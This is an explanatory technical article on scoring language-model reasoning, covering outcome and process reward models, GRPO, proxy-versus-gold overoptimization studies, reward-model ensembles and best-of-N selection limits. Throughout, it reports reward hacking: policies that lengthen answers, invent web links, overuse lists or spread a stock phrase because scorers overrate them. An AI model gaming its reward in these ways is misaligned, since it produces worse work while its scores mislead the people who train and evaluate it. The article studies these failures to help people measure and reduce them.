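# Separating reward signals for training and for evaluating language model reasoning

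## How reasoning is scored, and the three uses of a score

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning in steps and finishes with an answer. Developers turn that text into a numerical score to train the model, to pick the best of several solutions it has written to the same problem, and to report how good the finished model is. If the right answer is known, a short program can do the scoring. If it isn't, or if the steps matter as well as the answer, developers often train a second model to do it. A learned scorer is expensive to build, so developers have an obvious reason to use the same one for all three purposes. Whether that works depends on what mistakes the scorer makes and how they affect each use.

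The *policy* is the model that writes the solutions. A *scorer* is any program or model that assigns a number or a verdict to all or part of a solution. A *verifier* is a scorer that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect", whether it uses fixed rules, runs code or relies on a model's judgement.

### One solution, three scores

Take a school problem: a square garden has a perimeter of 16 metres; what is its area? Suppose the policy writes:

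1. A square has four equal sides, so each side is 16 ÷ 4 = 4 metres long.
2. The area of a square is four times the length of its side.
3. Four times 4 is 16, so the area is 16 square metres.

The answer is right, but step 2 is false. The area of a square is its side multiplied by itself, and the two rules agree here only because the side is 4. With a perimeter of 20 metres, the same reasoning would give 20 square metres instead of 25.

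An answer key compares 16 with 16 and returns full marks. The steps play no part in it.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a learned scorer that predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct. It takes in the whole solution and outputs one number $r$ between 0 and 1, with no need of the key. To train one, developers sample many solutions to problems with known answers, label each solution $y=1$ or $y=0$ by checking its answer, and adjust the model to minimize

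$$-\left[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right],$$

a quantity that shrinks as $r$ approaches the label. A decent ORM might give the garden solution 0.9. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, point out the weak spot in this recipe: a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets the same label as a good one. They add that earlier work trained useful ORMs on such labels all the same.

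A *process reward model* (PRM) rates each intermediate step. A good one might give the three steps in the garden example 0.98, 0.05 and 0.40 (all scores for this example are illustrative). Getting a single score for the whole solution requires combining them. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, which here is 0.05. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the scores, which gives about 0.02.

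A *false positive* is a wrong solution or step that the scorer accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct one that it rejects. In the garden example, the answer key and the ORM both produced a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning, but not if the aim is only the right number. A checker that compares character strings may produce a false negative by rejecting "sixteen" because the key holds "16".

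Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had people check solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter policy had reached the right answer. A substantial share contained flawed steps, and the share was larger for harder problems.

### Where step labels come from

A PRM is trained on labels for individual steps, which an answer key doesn't provide. Human annotators can mark each step, as they did for PRM800K, a public set of step labels on competition problems. This is slow and costly because the annotators must understand the mathematics.

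Wang and colleagues replaced the annotators with *rollouts*. They cut a solution off after the step being labeled and had a second model (the "completer") finish it $N$ times ($N=8$ in their experiments). They then checked the $N$ final answers against the answer key. If $K$ of them are right, the soft label for the step is $K/N$. The hard label is 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise.

In step 2 of the garden example, a completer that follows the false rule computes 4 × 4 and gets 16, and so does one that notices the mistake and corrects it. Very likely all eight completions succeed, and the false step earns a perfect label. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer." The label measures that potential correctly, but it doesn't measure whether the step is valid.

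A good step can also get a low label. *GenPRM* (2025) notes that on a hard problem the completer may fail repeatedly after a good step, and the step is then marked down for the completer's errors. *SCAN* (2025) traces most of the noise in rollout labels to the completer's limitations. The label depends on both the step and the completer, so a stronger completer could change the label even if the step stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a scorer trained on rollouts is closer to a value model, the reinforcement learning term for a predictor of future success, than to a checker of steps.

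Small samples also add noise. If the true chance of success from a step is one half, a soft label based on eight completions will be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 about 29 percent of the time. A hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds, so with eight completions, a step from which the completer succeeds only one time in ten still has a 57 percent chance of a label of 1. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues for training on the count itself, $K$ successes in $N$ trials, because a scorer trained to reproduce the exact fraction may fit sampling noise.

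A scorer trained on labels of success may miss errors that one trained on labels of validity would find. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on two datasets, the rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd*, which measure success, and the human labels from PRM800K, which measure validity. They then tested both scorers on solutions like the garden example, with a right answer and a wrong step. Averaged over four problem sets, the scorer trained on rollout labels located the error in 3.8 percent of cases, and the scorer trained on human labels did so in 38.2 percent. The datasets differ in more than the source of their labels, so the label source may not explain all of the gap, but the gap is very large and fits what we would expect from the garden example.

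### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a solution, a scorer assigns it a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward text more probable and low-reward text less probable. The policy receives no reference solution at this stage.

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy problem every attempt may earn it. The procedure needs something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each attempt with the policy's other attempts at the same problem. The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), the scorer returns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and solution $i$ receives the *advantage*

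$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the successful text more likely and the other texts less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

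If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is zero too, so the formula in *F-GRPO* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The full training objective also penalizes drift from a reference model, and that term still acts, but the policy learns nothing about the problem. This happens when every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes, it also happens whenever the scorer gives every attempt the same reward, however many are wrong. A scorer that accepts eight wrong solutions out of eight does no direct harm on that problem, but the attempts provide no training signal. Because GRPO trains on differences in reward, the scorer does harm when it accepts some wrong solutions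 and rejects others.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives a second consequence for a simplified form of GRPO without the division. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token (a word or word fragment) in a solution gets the same advantage. Suppose the garden solution scores 1 against the answer key and other attempts in its group failed. Training then reinforces the false statement "the area of a square is four times the length of its side" as strongly as the correct first step.

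This is the main argument for training on a PRM. DeepSeek tried that as well. In its process version of GRPO, the PRM scores every step of every solution in the group. The procedure normalizes these scores together and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. A low score on step 2 would count against the tokens of steps 1 and 2 but not those of step 3. In DeepSeek's tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the process version did better than the outcome version.

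The policy learns whatever earns reward, including outputs that a learned scorer mistakenly rates highly. *Reward hacking* means raising the training reward by exploiting the scorer's errors, without doing the intended task better. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects examples, including models that wrote longer responses because their scorers favoured length. Reward hacking doesn't require intent. If longer answers get higher scores, their advantages are positive, so training makes them more likely.

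DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and one reason it gave was that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. Earlier, in *DeepSeekMath*, it had kept retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output, mixed with 10 percent of older data, because it reasoned that an old reward model might not be adequate to supervise a changed policy.

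### Training, selection, evaluation

The *training scorer* supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. The *selection scorer* ranks candidate solutions when people use the model. It is most often used for *best-of-N*, which samples $N$ solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. The *evaluation scorer* produces the figure that developers report to show how good the model is.

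*Math-Shepherd* uses scores in all three ways. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a PRM built from rollout labels, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent. Selecting among several solutions with a PRM of the same design raised accuracy to 89.1 percent. They measured accuracy against an answer key, which was *held out* in the sense that the test problems were not used in training. But the evaluation was not fully independent of the PRM, because the PRM's labels also came from checking final answers. Both can miss false steps in a solution that reaches the right answer, so the six-point gain in accuracy does not show whether the policy writes fewer false steps.

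A scoring error has a different effect in each use. In evaluation, a false positive only inflates the reported number. In selection, it does damage only when the bad candidate outranks the good ones, and the policy does not change. In training, it reinforces the bad solution, so the policy will produce more solutions like it and the same error will come up more often in later scoring.

A score's success in one use is also weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from rollouts, a language model judge, and people. They tested each PRM on best-of-8 selection across seven mathematics benchmarks and on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. The ProcessBench F1 score balances accuracy on flawed and sound solutions.

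| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. But their best-of-8 scores span only one point, and a majority vote over the eight answers beat all three with 66.2 percent, so this is weak evidence that rollout labels are better for selection. A safer interpretation is that best-of-8 is barely sensitive to a difference in step checking that ProcessBench shows clearly. A PRM can do well on best-of-N by predicting whether the answer is correct, even if it misses bad steps.

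### Two starting positions

One view holds that a scorer good enough for evaluation should be good enough for training. An evaluation score stands in for a judgement that people would make if they had the time. If the score matches that judgement, it is the right training target, and any other target would train the policy toward something nobody means to measure. On this view, developers who refuse to train on a scorer because they suspect it has exploitable errors should explain why they trust its scores for the finished model.

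*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives some historical evidence that a better evaluation metric also makes a better reward. Researchers in machine translation and summarization used evaluation metrics as rewards well before the current reasoning models. The early metrics counted the words that an output shared with a reference text, and policies learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Metrics that compared meaning instead of words reduced this problem considerably.

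The opposing view is Goodhart's law, which Gehrmann states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a scorer used in GRPO has a single flaw, which is that it accepts any solution containing a certain stock phrase. Before training, the phrase appears in one solution in a thousand, so the flaw lowers the scorer's accuracy on a test set by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody notices. Then, during training, all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong, but one contains the phrase and is accepted. Its advantage is 2.65, while each of the others gets −0.38. If this happens on many problems, the phrase will spread throughout the policy's solutions. The original accuracy figure was correct for the solutions the policy wrote before training, but it doesn't describe the new ones. When optimization against an imperfect score goes so far that true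 quality stalls or falls, researchers call it *overoptimization*, and they have measured how it grows with the amount of optimization.

Gehrmann agrees with much of both views. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object, since both take in generated text and output a score for its quality, and both are prone to relying on superficial features. Yet the people who build them seldom read each other's work. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations between the fields made up less than 10 percent of the total, while reward-model papers gave almost 40 percent of their citations to other reward-model work.

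Two small experiments suggest that a language-model judge can be less accurate than a dedicated metric. On the hard part of a benchmark for judging translations, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters scored 86 percent on English-to-Chinese, while GPT-4o, the best of the much larger language models, scored 80. The metric roughly tied on English-to-German but did much worse on translations into English. On judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, a dedicated metric had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 for the best language-model judge.

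Even so, Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge. They should share methods for collecting data, testing scorers and checking that scores are well calibrated, but reward models and metrics cannot replace each other, because of Goodhart's law and the danger of a monoculture in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimizes. The first view is then roughly right about how to build a scorer, and the second about what happens to a scorer once a policy has trained against it.

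That advice does not specify how different the two scorers have to be. Two PRMs trained on the same rollout labels would be separate models, but both might well pass the garden solution.

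## Proxy and gold reward models: measuring overoptimization

To find out how much of a policy's higher reward reflects real improvement, researchers have to score its output with something other than the training scorer. People could do this, but tracking quality over a whole training run takes a great many judgements, which are expensive to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead of people. Later studies of overoptimization copied this design, in which the policy is optimized against one scorer and a second one measures the result.

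Their scorers are not ORMs or PRMs. Each is a *preference reward model*, which rates a whole response to any kind of prompt. To train one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response a judge prefers, and fit the scores $r$ so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

matches the recorded choices. Only differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to both changes nothing.

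### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI started from the company's 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the *gold* model. To collect 100,000 comparisons, they sampled pairs of responses from a policy and marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They then trained *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons.

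They then optimized the policy against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score during optimization. The proxy is the selection scorer in best-of-N and the training scorer in reinforcement learning. The gold model is the evaluation scorer in both, and the optimization never used it. Because gold scores were so easy to obtain, the researchers could run best-of-N with up to 60,000 candidates per prompt.

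One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge". With 100 candidates, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it selected a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

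The riddle also exposes a weakness of the design, since the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, not how far the gold model departs from what people want. They add that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, in which case results from the synthetic setting might not apply to real ones. Only an experiment in which the true reward can be computed exactly avoids the problem completely.

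### The two curves

The horizontal axis of the curves is the distance between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$. Gao and colleagues defined this distance as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ over responses $y$ sampled from $\pi$. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are rare under $\pi_0$.

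Best-of-N leaves the policy's parameters alone but still changes which responses come out. The standard formula for its divergence depends on $N$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N=16$ this is 1.84, and for $N=60{,}000$ it is 10.

Let $R$ be the average gold score of the optimized policy, with the starting policy's average set to zero and the standard deviation of gold scores as the unit. The curves that fitted best were

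$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it.

With illustrative best-of-N values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$, or about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25. Sampling more than that makes the selected response worse on average. In the reinforcement learning curve, the subtracted term grows more slowly, as $d\log d$ instead of $d^2$, so the decline is more gradual. That formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there.

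The best-of-N formula was chosen using data only up to $N=1{,}000$, and it still held when the experiment was extended to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a fit made after seeing all the data. The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would have seen steady progress both before and after the gold score peaked.

Two kinds of error contribute to the gap. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, selecting a high score partly selects for high noise. When both are normally distributed, the true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues explain the fall by the proxy's errors on responses unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding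 length well past the point where it helps. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to errors of this kind.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size. The peak gold score could therefore be predicted from the proxy's size. Overoptimization began later with larger proxies but still occurred at every size.

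Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times instead of once had no effect on the gold score, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization between the only two sizes tested, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at nearly the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

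Many training procedures subtract a penalty $\lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}$ from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In this experiment the penalty acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without raising the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a weak penalty is dangerous. The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, up to normalization. If the scorer overrates a response by 1 unit, the response's weight is multiplied by an extra 7.4 at $\lambda=0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\lambda=0.1$.

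KL divergence from the initial policy is a poor basis for comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. On two tasks, best-of-N came close to that limit, while GRPO and two other training methods fell well below it. When Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal proxy scores, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

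Another option is to replace the proxy as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ stages, with a newly trained proxy at each stage, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. This assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances add up, which they did not test. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports a test with GRPO on programs, where running the code gives the true score. With a fixed reward model, the true score fell by 90 percent while the reward model's score rose. Refitting the same reward model on a small (10 percent) stream of execution results kept the true score six times as high as with the fixed model. It also outperformed refitting on the same number of labels from a language-model judge.

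### Splitting the preference data

Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had tried to get a second scorer with fewer resources. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) split a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, and the other only scored the resulting policy. The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model's error on a held-out test set shows how much it has overfitted its training set.

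The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training score was higher than the test score, and the gap widened. The experiment used seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust. Bai and colleagues also noticed that reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ over much of training, which is why Gao and colleagues plotted their curves against that quantity.

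A gap between the scores is good evidence of overoptimization, but agreement is weaker evidence of its absence. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way. For example, their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Random halves of the dataset would both contain this preference, so a policy that learned to invent links could score well with either model. Splitting the data exposes errors specific to the comparisons in one half, but not errors that come from the annotators.

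The two reward models also started from language models with the same pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue that the split may therefore understate reward hacking. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text each was trained on, and built five reward models from each. All 25 did about equally well on ordinary test data. The researchers then used one reward model for best-of-N selection and scored the selected responses with the others. Scores were clearly higher from reward models that shared the selector's pretraining run than from the rest, so two reward models can share errors that don't come from the preference data.

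Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare policies from different points in training. The policies improved, but by less than the reward models predicted.

### A worked example with two imperfect scorers

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors can distort an evaluation. For each candidate solution, let $G$ be its true quality, $P$ its score from the selection scorer, and $S$ its score from a second scorer not used for selection. We assume that the three are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy generates $N=16$ independent candidates, and we select the one with the highest $P$.

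The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. This average, $m_N$, is the apparent gain on the selection scorer.

To get the true gain, let $\rho$ be the correlation between $P$ and $G$. Under the normal assumption,

$$G=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is independent of $P$ and has mean 0. Selection uses only $P$, so the winner's $Z$ still averages 0. The expected true quality of the winner is therefore $\rho\,m_N$. Reddy and Karmakar prove the result in this form. With $\rho=0.5$, the true gain is $0.5\times1.77=0.88$, half of what the selection scorer indicates.

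By the same argument, if $P$ and the second scorer $S$ have correlation $c$, the winner's expected score on $S$ is $c\,m_N$. Suppose $S$ also correlates 0.5 with the truth. If the two scorers' errors are independent, the scorers agree only because both track quality, so $c=0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and the winner's expected score on $S$ is 0.44. Dividing this by 0.5, the correlation of $S$ with the truth, corrects for the noise in $S$ and recovers the true gain of 0.88.

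Now let the errors be correlated. With both scorers at 0.5, the correlation between them is

$$c=0.25+0.75\,q,$$

where $q$ is the correlation between their errors. If $q$ is two thirds, $c$ is 0.75. The second scorer reads 1.32, and the same correction turns this into 2.65.

| Relation between the two scorers | $c$ | Second scorer reads | After dividing by 0.5 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
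| Independent errors | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Shared errors, $q=2/3$ | 0.75 | 1.32 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| The same scorer used twice | 1.00 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 0.88 |

When the scorers share errors, the corrected figure is three times the true value, even though the second scorer is as accurate as before and was not used for selection. The last row is the limiting case, in which the same scorer is used for both selection and evaluation.

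A developer could not detect the problem by changing the number of candidates, because the true gain and the estimated gain are both proportional to $m_N$, which makes the estimate three times too high at every $N$. The scores alone are not enough either. Two scorers that correlate at 0.75 might share errors, or they might have independent errors and each correlate at 0.87 with the truth. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs a sample of solutions whose quality is known. The developer can measure each scorer's correlation with the truth on that sample, then compare the product of the two with the correlation between the scorers. If the correlation between the scorers is much higher than the product, they share errors.

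Such a check applies to the solutions in the sample, and its result may not hold after training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced agreement between reward models, and that agreement was lower between models from different pretraining runs.

### Averaging several reward models

If one reward model makes errors that another doesn't, combining them should help. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula. When $k$ judges each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $q$, the variance of the average error is

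$$\sigma^2\left[q+\frac{1-q}{k}\right].$$

Averaging more judges shrinks the second term but not the first. In the worked example, replacing the selection scorer with the average of five equally accurate scorers raises the true gain from 0.88 to 1.40 if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of two thirds, the gain rises only to 0.99, and even infinitely many scorers would raise it only to 1.02. Panels of language-model judges have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones.

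Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and groups of five proxies. The proxies in a group shared pretraining and data and differed only in random seed. In some runs, they flipped 25 percent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies.

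In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, taking the lowest score in the ensemble and penalizing disagreement among its members each removed visible overoptimization. Averaging the scores failed when the labels were noisy, since one proxy that greatly overrates a response can still raise the average. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement methods reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated the rest without noticeably hurting performance. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, and the policy ended up considerably worse. Gao and colleagues had found the KL penalty less helpful.

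Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference labels. On summarizing Reddit posts, they compared the selected summary with one from the policy before optimization, using a larger reward model as the judge. The selected summary won 85.3 percent of the time with an average single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90 percent with an ensemble from five different runs. Varying the pretraining gives a modest benefit but requires pretraining several models.

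Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. When a policy was trained to be a helpful assistant, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. In summarization, the summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the training had no disagreement to penalize. Ensembles are good at signalling uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but optimization can move a policy far from that data, to responses that all the members overrate in the same way.

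Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a version of this. As the number of independently trained reward models grows, the policy optimized against their mean approaches the one optimized against the average reward model, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. Reward hacking disappears in the limit if the average model equals the true reward, but if all the models share a bias, the policy converges to one that reflects that bias.

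The choice of evaluation scorer also affected the findings, and a scorer with a different origin was more informative than a larger one. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they then used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data, they found more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

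### When more candidates stop helping

In the worked example, a weak scorer slows improvement but never reverses it, since $\rho\,m_N$ always rises with $N$. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 needs just under 3,000 candidates to match what a perfect scorer achieves with 16. Reddy and Karmakar also give an approximation for large $N$, $N^{1/\rho^2}$, but it would put the number at 65,536, and they warn against using it at practical sizes.

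They also found that ordinary correlation can predict best-of-N gains poorly outside the normal model. In one artificial programming task, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 realized only 32 percent of a perfect scorer's gain at $N=4{,}096$. Some language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 realized 74 percent at $N=32$, because best-of-N depends on how the top candidates are ordered, and these judges ranked them well despite a poor overall fit. A prediction based on rank correlation was much closer to the actual gains.

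Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show when the curve turns down. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct solution and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let the scores of correct solutions have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect solutions $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, with normal distributions for both. If $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls toward zero. With few candidates, the higher average of the correct solutions decides the contest. With many, the wider spread of the incorrect ones produces the top score. The two maxima draw level at roughly $N^\star$ candidates, where

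$$\log N^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

If the means differ by 1, $N^\star$ is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25 and about 7 when they differ by 0.5. A scorer's average accuracy on pairs of solutions would be a poor indicator of this, because it mostly reflects typical scores rather than extreme ones.

Yano and colleagues propose estimating the turning point without labels, by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the observed scores and assuming that the one with the higher mean contains the correct solutions. This requires the scorer to rate correct solutions higher on average, so the assumption is least safe when the scorer is least accurate. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead uses labeled outcomes to check how true quality varies with rank among the top scores, and sets the number of candidates accordingly. *Inference-Time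 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also looks for the $N$ at which true reward peaks.

A verifier has a simpler limit, since its verdicts don't rank the candidates it accepts. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is correct, $t$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Once $N$ is large enough that some candidate almost surely passes, the accuracy of a randomly chosen accepted candidate is

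$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}.$$

Further sampling can't raise it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that with small budgets, by contrast, false positives do little harm, and the loss from them is at most $N$ times the average false-positive rate.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of verifier errors on 512 grade-school problems with 32 sampled solutions each. A perfect verifier selected a correct answer for 77.2 percent of the problems, the most that these samples allowed. Flipping 10 percent of its verdicts at random lowered this to 53.1 percent, and flipping 30 percent lowered it to 28.7 percent. Selecting at random gave about 21 percent. With $p=0.21$ and 10 percent errors, the formula predicts about 70 percent, well above the measured 53.1, probably because the problems varied in difficulty. On a hard problem, few candidates are correct, so even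 a low false positive rate can make most of the accepted solutions wrong.

The evaluation scorer can also be overoptimized when developers use it to choose between versions of a model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through a case in which a proposed change makes the model worse by an amount $e$, and the measurement has random error with standard deviation $e$. A developer who accepts the change only if it measures as an improvement will accept it about 16 percent of the time. When that happens, the measurement is too high by $1.53e$ on average, so a real loss of $e$ appears as a gain of about half that size. Measuring the accepted version again on fresh problems would correct an error that came from the choice of problems. An error that came from the scorer would recur, and detecting it requires a scorer with different errors.

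## Ranking candidate solutions by their steps: PRM800K and its successors

For mathematics problems with known answers, developers can use the answer key as a second scorer, and its errors are unlike those of a learned model. Early research on step scoring used a learned scorer to select among candidate solutions and the key to evaluate the results. In most of these experiments, researchers did not train the policy on the scores.

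Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used this procedure in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They built GSM8K for the purpose, fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on it, and trained an ORM, which they called a verifier, on 100 of that model's solutions to each training problem. Using the ORM to pick the best of 100 solutions to each test problem raised accuracy by about as much as making the policy 30 times larger.

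With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the pool grew to 400 candidates and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger pools contain solutions that the scorer wrongly rates highly, an effect that Gao and colleagues measured a year later. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a small ORM ranking a large model's solutions did much better than a large ORM ranking a small model's solutions. They inferred that the ORM might rely on coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly. Comparing final answers with the answer key couldn't test this inference, because it doesn't assess the work.

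### People check the reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared ORMs with PRMs on GSM8K, starting from a 70-billion-parameter language model. To label steps for the PRM, human annotators read each solution beside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the policy would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake was labeled correct, and the mistake and every later step were labeled incorrect. The final dataset had only 1,560 solutions, with just under 10,000 step labels, so the researchers initialized the PRM with the ORM's parameters.

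For each test problem, the policy wrote 96 solutions. The researchers added up the scores of solutions that shared an answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution with that answer. They checked the final answers against an answer key. For each of ten models, annotators then looked for wrong steps in the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems. In one solution to a problem about face masks, the policy wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right answer, 12.

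The cleanest comparison keeps the policy fixed (a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions) and changes only the selection method:

| Selection method | Wrong final answer (%) | Wrong step despite a right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

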